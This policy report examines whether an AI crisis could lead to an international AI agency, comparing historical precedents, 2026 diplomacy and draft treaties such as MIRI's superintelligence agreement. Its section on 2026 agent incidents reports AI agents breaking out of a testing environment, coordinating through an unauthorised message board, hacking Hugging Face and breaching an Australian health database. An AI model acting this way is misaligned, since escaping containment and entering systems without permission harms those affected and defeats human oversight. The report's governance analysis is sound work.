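Of the features that might make an AI crisis open a window for an international agency, harm across borders has the best historical support. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad, but Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, and governments adopted conventions on nuclear accidents the same year, in 1986. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but most of the damage was in Japan, and governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Fukushima isn't a clean test, though, because the 1986 conventions already existed and left less to agree on.

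The evidence is mixed on whether a crisis needs a clear cause to open a window. Experts could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, whereas governments still argue about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The Option Space describes that argument as a notable barrier to cooperation. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They relied on a 1974 theory that industrial chemicals called CFCs destroy ozone. This suggests that an unconfirmed cause may be enough if most governments find it credible.

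The ozone case is also the best evidence that a usable solution matters. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, and it switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. A usable solution therefore needs to include an affordable way for the industry to comply, as well as a draft text.

There is weaker evidence that shared exposure to a crisis would open a window. COVID-19 killed large numbers of people in many countries, including the United States and China, and those two governments drew further apart. The HFC talks, by contrast, began to progress after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to cooperate on a problem that was not an emergency for either of them. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the two governments wanted the same remedy. A common threat might lead them to want the same remedy, but it is an inference that this would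 happen with AI.

Chernobyl is the main evidence for the importance of trusted experts and an existing forum. The IAEA supplied both, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The Option Space argues that Cold War rivals would probably have needed years to set up another forum. Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own three cases, and think that attempts to build expertise, institutions and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a partial counterexample. A group of willing governments negotiated it in 14 months outside the established disarmament forum, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

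The set of cases is small, and The Option Space chose them partly because people who write about AI often cite them. It offers the conditions as a rough guide to what might matter.

### Three possible crises

No AI incident has yet produced a binding international agreement, so applying these conditions to AI is guesswork informed by other fields. The table applies them to three scenarios.

| Condition | Infrastructure failure in several countries, traced to an AI system | AI-assisted biological attack of disputed origin | Loss of control inside one company |
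|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Met, once investigators have traced it | Not met | Clear to the company; others depend on what it discloses |
| Harm across borders | Met | Met if the disease spreads | Not met |
| United States and China both exposed | Only if the failure reaches systems that both use | Met if the disease spreads widely | Not directly |
| Trusted experts | Partly met: engineers can study the failure, but companies hold the AI records | Partly met for the disease, hardly at all for the AI's role | Mostly the company's own staff |
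| Existing forum | Partly met, through bodies for energy, telecoms or cybersecurity | Met for disease and weapons, not for AI | National regulators |
| Usable solution | Duties to warn and assist other countries | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; a ban that is hard to verify | Testing and reporting rules, mostly national |

An infrastructure failure would be the crisis most like Chernobyl. The Option Space describes a scenario in which a rogue AI system shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week. Investigators would still have to separate the model's behaviour from the operator's decision to connect it and from anything a hostile user told it to do. Electricity grids are also regional, so a blackout across Europe could leave both the United States and China unaffected. A failure in cloud computing or payments would be more likely to affect both.

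The WannaCry attack is a reason to be cautious about expecting an AI crisis to produce an international agency. The attack crossed borders within hours, and the American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea, but no treaty followed. If an AI failure did lead to an agreement, it would most likely resemble the conventions on warning and assistance adopted after Chernobyl. Governments could probably give those tasks to an existing organisation.

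A biological attack would probably do the most harm of the three, but governments might argue first about whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and then about whether AI had given the attackers help they could not have found elsewhere. If the attackers had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no company would have a record of what they asked it.

Governments might also turn to a different institution. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected the text in 2001. An attack could lead governments to revive that text, with AI as one item in negotiations about biological weapons. The crisis would then open a window, but it would be of limited use to people with a charter for an AI agency.

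Loss of control inside one AI company looks most like Three Mile Island. The home government could respond with its own rules, and other countries could treat the incident as a lesson. The incident might still matter later, as Three Mile Island did. After that accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance. When Chernobyl made reactor safety an international problem, operators around the world used the institute as a model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Rules that AI companies adopt after a contained incident could spread in the same way, though they would be rules for an industry body, not an intergovernmental one.

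### The agent incidents of 2026

The real events of 2026 began like the company scenario and then crossed a border. In July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) takes this account from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Anthropic had also reported agents getting into outside systems without permission, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*

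On 23 September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The agent had breached the Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

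These incidents meet some of the conditions better than others. The cause was fairly clear, mainly because the developer admitted it. The Australian breach crossed a border but did little harm. The agents in both well-known cases came from an American company, and neither case was obviously a problem for China. The UN had experts who could describe the Hugging Face hack within about two months, and a Security Council willing to discuss it, but neither had any power over the companies.

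The Australian case resembles Chernobyl because those affected were not warned promptly, and this matters more than the size of the harm. The Option Space points out that Three Mile Island exposed no gap in international law, whereas Chernobyl showed that countries had no duty to warn their neighbours. Australia went about three months without knowing that a foreign company's agent had entered a government system. An agreement on reporting incidents would address that directly and require much less of governments than an agency with inspectors.

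### What companies and governments asked for

Some of the pressure for international action came from AI companies and their employees. In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", Gizmodo reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

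Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September and called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that they did not help work out the details. A separate September agreement among US companies reportedly centred on self-regulation, but its terms are not established, so it can't count as evidence either way.

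Governments made the most direct request for an institution. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it. Others could still join, and by the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

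They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability levels. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

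President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the appeal, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China's ambassador took the opposite position.

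The outside speakers at that meeting asked for narrower measures than an agency. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast incident reporting. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted governments to have ways to assess frontier models and verify commitments.

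Within three days the United States and China had agreed to something of this kind. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By comparison, the 1986 notification convention specified which accidents countries had to report and what information they had to send.

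On 9 November governments, researchers and companies meeting in Paris produced another declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed that transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification needed quick results, and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Later that month UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks that would include every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

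The UN's members then divided over a much smaller matter. On 25 November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution introduced by Russia. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the text would confirm that the UN has a role in convening talks on civilian AI and development, and it also covers support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

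Some of the countries that opposed Russia's text had backed the September appeal for an international institution, so the 57 votes against the text should not be read as opposition to an AI agency. Norway, which voted against, had helped to launch the appeal, and Ireland, Canada and Australia had signed it. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected because the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The vote does show how hard it is to get a common text on AI through the UN, even one with modest aims.

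There is no evidence so far that any government took up an existing draft treaty or charter for an AI agency, although outside drafts were available. The September appeal came closest. It named three functions for an institution but left out its membership, voting rules and powers over a country that refused to cooperate. Russia's resolution was a government text, but it concerned UN discussions and would not have set up an agency.

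### Has a window begun to open?

The events of 2026 could mean that a crisis window has begun to open. In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. More than twenty governments asked for work on an institution with some role in verification. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had usually warned governments against slowing them down, asked for a slower pace. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face hack, even though they were competing over the same technology.

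Small bilateral steps can also lead to larger ones. One of the first results of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Option Space suggests that the hotline and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the arms limitation agreements of 1972. An AI incident channel could develop in the same way, particularly if officials use it and come to trust it.

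The other reading is that attention has risen but American and Chinese interests have not aligned. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also expressed reluctance about further guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, insisting that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

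Some of the bilateral progress also looks less new given what came before it. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An earlier surge of attention, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, led to national AI safety institutes and a declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, but no binding agreement.

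For an agency, the second reading fits the evidence better. Everything the United States accepted in 2026 left it free to develop AI as it liked, and it openly opposed global governance. The countries that signed the September appeal could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as governments did on landmines, but they could not inspect laboratories in countries that stayed out. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". The companies' change of position is less helpful than DuPont's was, because DuPont had a profitable substitute to sell, while AI companies would be giving up a lead.

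A window seems more likely to be open for incident reporting. Company leaders, the signatories of the September appeal and the participants in Paris all asked for it, and the United States and China accepted a limited form of it. It would also address what went wrong in Australia. A short text that defined a serious incident, set a deadline for warning other countries and named an office to receive the warning would have a better chance than a full charter. Burnham could sponsor such a text, since he plans to broker an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, but he would still need to persuade Washington and Beijing.

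## What designs for an international AI agency already exist?

A government that wanted to act on the September 2026 appeal for an international institution could have started from several existing drafts. Most of them would create a body much more powerful than an incident-reporting office, and only some are detailed enough to put before negotiators.

The most complete design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI thinks that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The text, published in November 2025, has 15 articles with commentary. An earlier version, which Scher described in the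 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, had 16. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings that July.

Two other drafts are written as treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a 2025 book about superintelligence, shares most of its wording with the MIRI agreement but creates a different kind of agency. Miotti (2023), with Akash Wasil, earlier drafted 14 articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

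The remaining designs are less formal. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) end *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of earlier proposals, with a list of provisions for what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for a joint body that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in a newspaper article, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026).

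Drafts written in treaty language do not always specify more than informal ones. Miotti's treaty text names a depositary and six official languages but leaves the agency itself to later negotiation, so it is not a full blueprint in the sense used here. Forethought's proposal is informal but specifies members, voting shares and majorities.

| | MIRI agreement, 2025 | Compute cap treaty, 2023 | Conditional treaty, 2025 | Joint AGI project, 2026 | International AI Agency, 2026 |
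|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Any country | Must include the United States and China | Nine founding countries; others can buy shares | A coalition of willing countries, scientists, civil society and companies |
| What it forbids | Training above a compute threshold, some research, undeclared chip clusters | Developing, owning or using AI above a compute threshold | Continuing to develop a model that auditors judge too risky | Frontier training outside the project | Nothing |
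| What it may inspect | Data centres, chip factories, training code and data, researchers' work | Left to negotiation, after countries report their own hardware | Models, security, management and the supply of computing power | The project's own data centres, which founders can shut down | Not stated |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A yearly conference with no voting rule | AI safety institutes with no voting rule | Votes in proportion to shares, with 52% for the United States | Not stated |
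| Response to breaches | Sanctions, then cyber or military action | Reports to the UN Security Council | Each government enforces the rules | Exclusion from AI-related trade | Not stated |
| Entry into force | No rule | 60 days after the second ratification | No rule | A group of democracies makes a deal with the United States, then invites others | Could start without a universal treaty |
| Main gaps | Technical annexes, staff, start-up rules | The agency | The threshold, and what happens when institutes disagree | Permanent arrangements, postponed to 2045 at the latest | Powers, votes and budget |

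### Two governments in charge

Article I of the MIRI agreement forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the later articles restrict the computing power, chips and research needed to build one. Article II defines any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, and Article XII allows members to use force against such attempts.

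Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy and the budget, appoints a Director-General and approves inspections of suspected sites. Both governments must agree to each decision. The Technical Body does the daily work under the Director-General, and its seven divisions handle tasks such as tracking chips and controlling research. In an emergency the Director-General can change the most important technical limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

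Other countries would have little say. They could request inspections, send a representative to the research division and recommend amendments. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. A member that objected could leave under Article XV with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues argue that the Council reflects who leads in AI and that a small group can change the rules quickly. Even so, Britain, France and India seem unlikely to accept these terms unless they fear losing access to chips.

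The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives other countries much more power. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference in which every member had one vote, and a 15-member council with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Eight council members could order an inspection in the United States or China against that government's wishes, whereas the MIRI agreement lets either country block inspections of its own sites. The drafts differ on the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, whether a great power should have a veto.

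The MIRI agreement partly offsets the veto. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each check on the other country independently, using all of the technical body's information, and either government could act on the results without a vote. Acheson and Lippmann argued in 1946 that great powers would do this anyway.

### Controls on training and chips

Article IV sets two compute thresholds. It bans training above the higher one and does not restrict training below the lower one. For training in between, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

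The commentary on the same article describes a milder rule, "reporting but not approval". In the If Anyone Builds It draft, approval is automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Negotiators would have to choose among these rules. Under the article as written, once Brazil had joined, a Brazilian university would need permission from two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model.

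Article V applies to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Members would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded university laboratories but hardly any individuals. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find, gather and register its clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

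An appendix contradicts the single deadline in Article V by setting different registration dates for different cluster sizes. Registration would be due on the first day for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, by day 10 for clusters of 1,000, by day 100 for clusters of 100, and in the second year for clusters of 16. These dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to train a model of the banned size (about 12 days for 1,000 H100s and two years for 16), so the most urgent cases come first.

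The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic for small clusters. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Smuggled chips would not appear in ordinary sales records.

Under Article VI, the technical body would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Taiwan's disputed status would make signing difficult, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation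 Treaty.

Article VII would let members keep running existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody was secretly training new ones. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat a job to see whether the operator had described it correctly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables could prevent training but still let models run. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think it could take two to five years to develop. If the technical body could not get enough assurance about how a group of chips was being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

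### Limits on research, and the use of force

Chip controls would fail if researchers learned to train powerful models with far fewer chips. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

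To enforce this, Article IX has each country set up or name an agency with power to impose penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work, so tracking them is at least conceivable. But they accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. Monitoring researchers is probably the weakest part of the verification system, and it would also intrude most on private life.

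Article X gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The host must approve each inspector, which gives it another way to cause delay, though the technical body would try to keep a list of pre-approved inspectors. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum in other member countries. Under Article XI, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained under supervision to see whether the limits still make sense.

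Article XII, the most controversial, lets a member sabotage computer systems, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military means, including in a country that never joined. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

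Only members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The article relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence against armed attack, and governments disagree about how far in advance of an attack that right applies. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would act against a threat of this size in any case, and that stating the conditions openly makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. That argument is reasonable if both great powers already believe superintelligence could kill everyone, but to a government that does not believe this, the article looks like permission for others to bomb its data centres.

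Non-members also could not normally buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, but they could rent computing power in a member country, where inspectors would monitor its use. Access to chips would therefore be the main reward for joining.

### MIRI's path to adoption

MIRI envisions governments accepting all this in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and tracking the chips in their own territory. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems, and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together, and other countries would join the resulting agreement.

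The full draft adds two later stages, in which countries work out how to build superintelligence safely and eventually build it. It therefore contains both a central institution suited to a founding-moment strategy and an incremental route towards it. The US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of MIRI's second stage, though as far as is publicly known it doesn't cover advance notice of training runs.

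### Other ways to limit development

Miotti's treaty is simpler and in one respect stricter. It bans developing, possessing or using AI systems above its main threshold, while the MIRI agreement lets people keep using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above Miotti's threshold in mid-2025, and a country that joined Miotti's treaty would have to withdraw them.

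Its enforcement is much weaker. Countries would report the location of their own hardware and negotiate "in good faith" about an agency to verify the reports. They would refer suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The treaty would enter into force once any two countries ratified it, even two small ones with no AI industry. A low ratification threshold worked well for the Chernobyl conventions because a warning is useful even if only a few countries promise one, but a ban on frontier AI achieves almost nothing until the countries that develop it have joined.

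Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty with no fixed ban. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to accept checks on their models, security and management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development was paused.

This proposal asks less of governments than the MIRI agreement, and it uses institutes that several countries already have. But in China several bodies share the work instead of a single official institute, and the proposal has no procedure for when an American institute judges a model safe and a Chinese one disagrees. It also depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. MIRI objects that a test may come too late, so a developer has to stop before a dangerous model exists.

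Their review covers other designs that try to solve the enforcement problem. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint laboratory to train the more powerful models, and would ban everyone from training above a higher limit. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also included a joint laboratory in their framework convention.

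### A joint project to build AGI

Proposals for a joint laboratory often use the name "CERN for AI", after the European centre for particle physics. Forethought instead models its version on Intelsat, the organisation that a small group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The AI project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to do the training for them.

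The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

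On the rules as summarised, the first of those safeguards could disappear. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American share of the votes that remained would be:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5%

The United States would then have two-thirds by itself, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty could prevent this with a sentence on how to count shares that carry no vote.

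Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to its AI as well as their shares. If a country refused, the project would exclude it from AI-related trade.

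The project would train models perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to gain a lead that it could later use to slow down. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development at first. Scher and colleagues reject the idea because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such a system safe. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a single developer with a large lead would stop in time. Forethought presents its plan as unfinished and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but published the details anyway because an event could suddenly make an international project politically possible.

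### An agency described by its functions

Chesterman and Hall want an agency that would maintain scientific evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They would start with a coalition of willing countries instead of waiting for the United States and China, and build on the existing network of national AI institutes.

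They describe a blueprint as the next step, so they evidently don't regard their article as one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions a more ambitious 2025 proposal, by a writer called Robinson, for an agency of the same name. The United Nations would convene it, and the United States and China would establish a first version through negotiations by 2028. The paper also cites a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, which found seven models for international AI institutions. The IAEA is a frequent example of the models that enforce rules.

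### The first ninety days of the MIRI agreement

The draft MIRI agreement contains no procedure for the United States and China to make it binding. Several of its deadlines run from entry into force, but it has no rule on when that happens, how many countries must ratify it, or who keeps the signed text. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

On the first day, training above the higher threshold would have to stop. Supervised training would also stop, because there would be no inspectors to approve it and no techniques on the permitted list. Article VI halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not in place, which at that point would be everywhere in the two countries. It would not bind Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, until somebody negotiated a separate arrangement. People could keep using existing AI services.

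The Executive Council would need to meet at once. The draft does not specify who would represent each government, where they would meet or who would chair. They would first have to choose a Director-General. If they could not agree, nobody would be in charge of the technical body, because the draft does not provide for an acting head. It also has no procedure for adding a third country to the Council, although each new member would add another veto.

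Arranging money and staff would take up much of the first month. The two governments would pay for the regular budget, but they would have to agree on its size and how to divide it, and Congress would have to approve the American share. The draft names seven divisions without estimating how many people they need. It doesn't choose a headquarters or give inspectors legal immunity. The new body would start with no equipment, whereas the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Many of the people qualified to inspect data centres would be working for the companies that run them.

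In the second month, the technical body would have to turn a list of possible inspection methods into procedures. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of factories and the certification of destroyed chips to annexes that have not been written. Negotiators would also have to decide what a Chinese inspector could see in an American military data centre, and what an American inspector could see in a Chinese one. Article VII allows special treatment for sensitive sites but does not define it. Since monitoring built into chips is years away, the first inspections would depend on people, cameras, power meters and low-bandwidth cables.

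National law would also cause delays. The American government would need legal powers to make companies register their chips, and might owe them compensation if it took control of any. A ban on publishing research would probably be challenged in court. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether applying this rule to information from private citizens is constitutional.

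By day 90 the two governments could probably have located each other's largest data centres, a task Scher and colleagues expect to take days or weeks. The complete registers would not be due for another month. Both governments would have stopped frontier training on the first day, but neither could yet be confident that the other had no hidden clusters.

The consensus rule makes this period riskier, because a disagreement in the Council would leave the bans in force while the inspectorate had no head, budget or procedures. A government that preferred weak inspection could get it by withholding consent, and the other government might then leave.

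Drafters could reduce these problems now, without any new technology, by adding a rule on entry into force, a temporary budget, an acting head and a first list of permitted techniques. Governments have also handled such problems by setting up a preparatory commission before a treaty takes effect, as they did for the chemical weapons inspectorate, whose commission worked from 1993 to 1997.

### Drafts without a ministry

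None of the AI drafts comes from a government, whereas Keynes and White wrote their monetary plans inside the treasuries that would later negotiate them. A research institute produced the MIRI agreement, Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, and two of the three people who drafted the conditional treaty worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Chesterman and Hall are academics who served on the UN's AI advisory body.

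British and American officials could find out what Congress would reject and change their plans, whereas outside drafters have to guess. The MIRI agreement says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and that many of its numbers are guesses. The drafters also cannot see the intelligence on hidden data centres that would show whether their inspection system could work.

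Among the 2025 and 2026 texts, the ones closest to government are the least detailed. Chesterman and Hall list functions, as does the September appeal that leaders signed, while MIRI specifies details down to the number of hours allowed for answering a complaint. One likely reason is that leaders can endorse a list of functions without deciding who gets a veto. Once an official writes down a voting rule, some of the governments that supported the general idea will object.

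Forethought suggests that several democracies form a group first and then bargain with the United States. Chesterman and Hall say a partly similar group, made up of the Gulf states and eight other countries, could build momentum. Four of the eight (Britain, France, India and Japan) had not signed the appeal when Norway and Finland launched it.

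## How fast does a draft AI agreement go out of date?

The MIRI agreement limits the number of computing operations a developer can use to train an AI model, and it sets those limits to suit the models of mid-2025. As researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, the same limits allow more capable models. On current estimates, some of the limits would lose most of their effect within two to four years, so governments would have to check them before using the draft in a crisis.

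### Why drafts count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but the number of operations is easier to predict. A developer can estimate it in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they run. Arms control agreements have also set numerical caps, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, while developers keep getting more capability from each operation.

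The agreement bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) or further training an existing model with more than 10²³. Supervision of new training begins at 10²². Scher and colleagues set the limit for new models slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave some room for better algorithms.

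The lower threshold matches the limit on unregistered hardware. Sixteen H100 chips, the most an owner could keep outside a declared facility, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

### A worked example

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast these requirements fall. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, to estimate how much capability extra computing adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the operations needed for a given capability fall sixfold each year.

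Suppose a capability needs 10²⁴ operations today. After *t* years it needs:

10²⁴ ÷ 6ᵗ

This gives about 1.7 × 10²³ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. The total falls below 10²² after about 2.6 years, and a developer could then train the model without telling anyone. The sixteen unregistered chips would need two years to train it at the start, four months a year later, and 20 days a year after that.

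| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.1 years |

Scher and colleagues took the threefold rate for their draft from earlier research, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same figure. The ninefold rate is a second estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models. The full range for their main estimate is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the example is only a rough guide.

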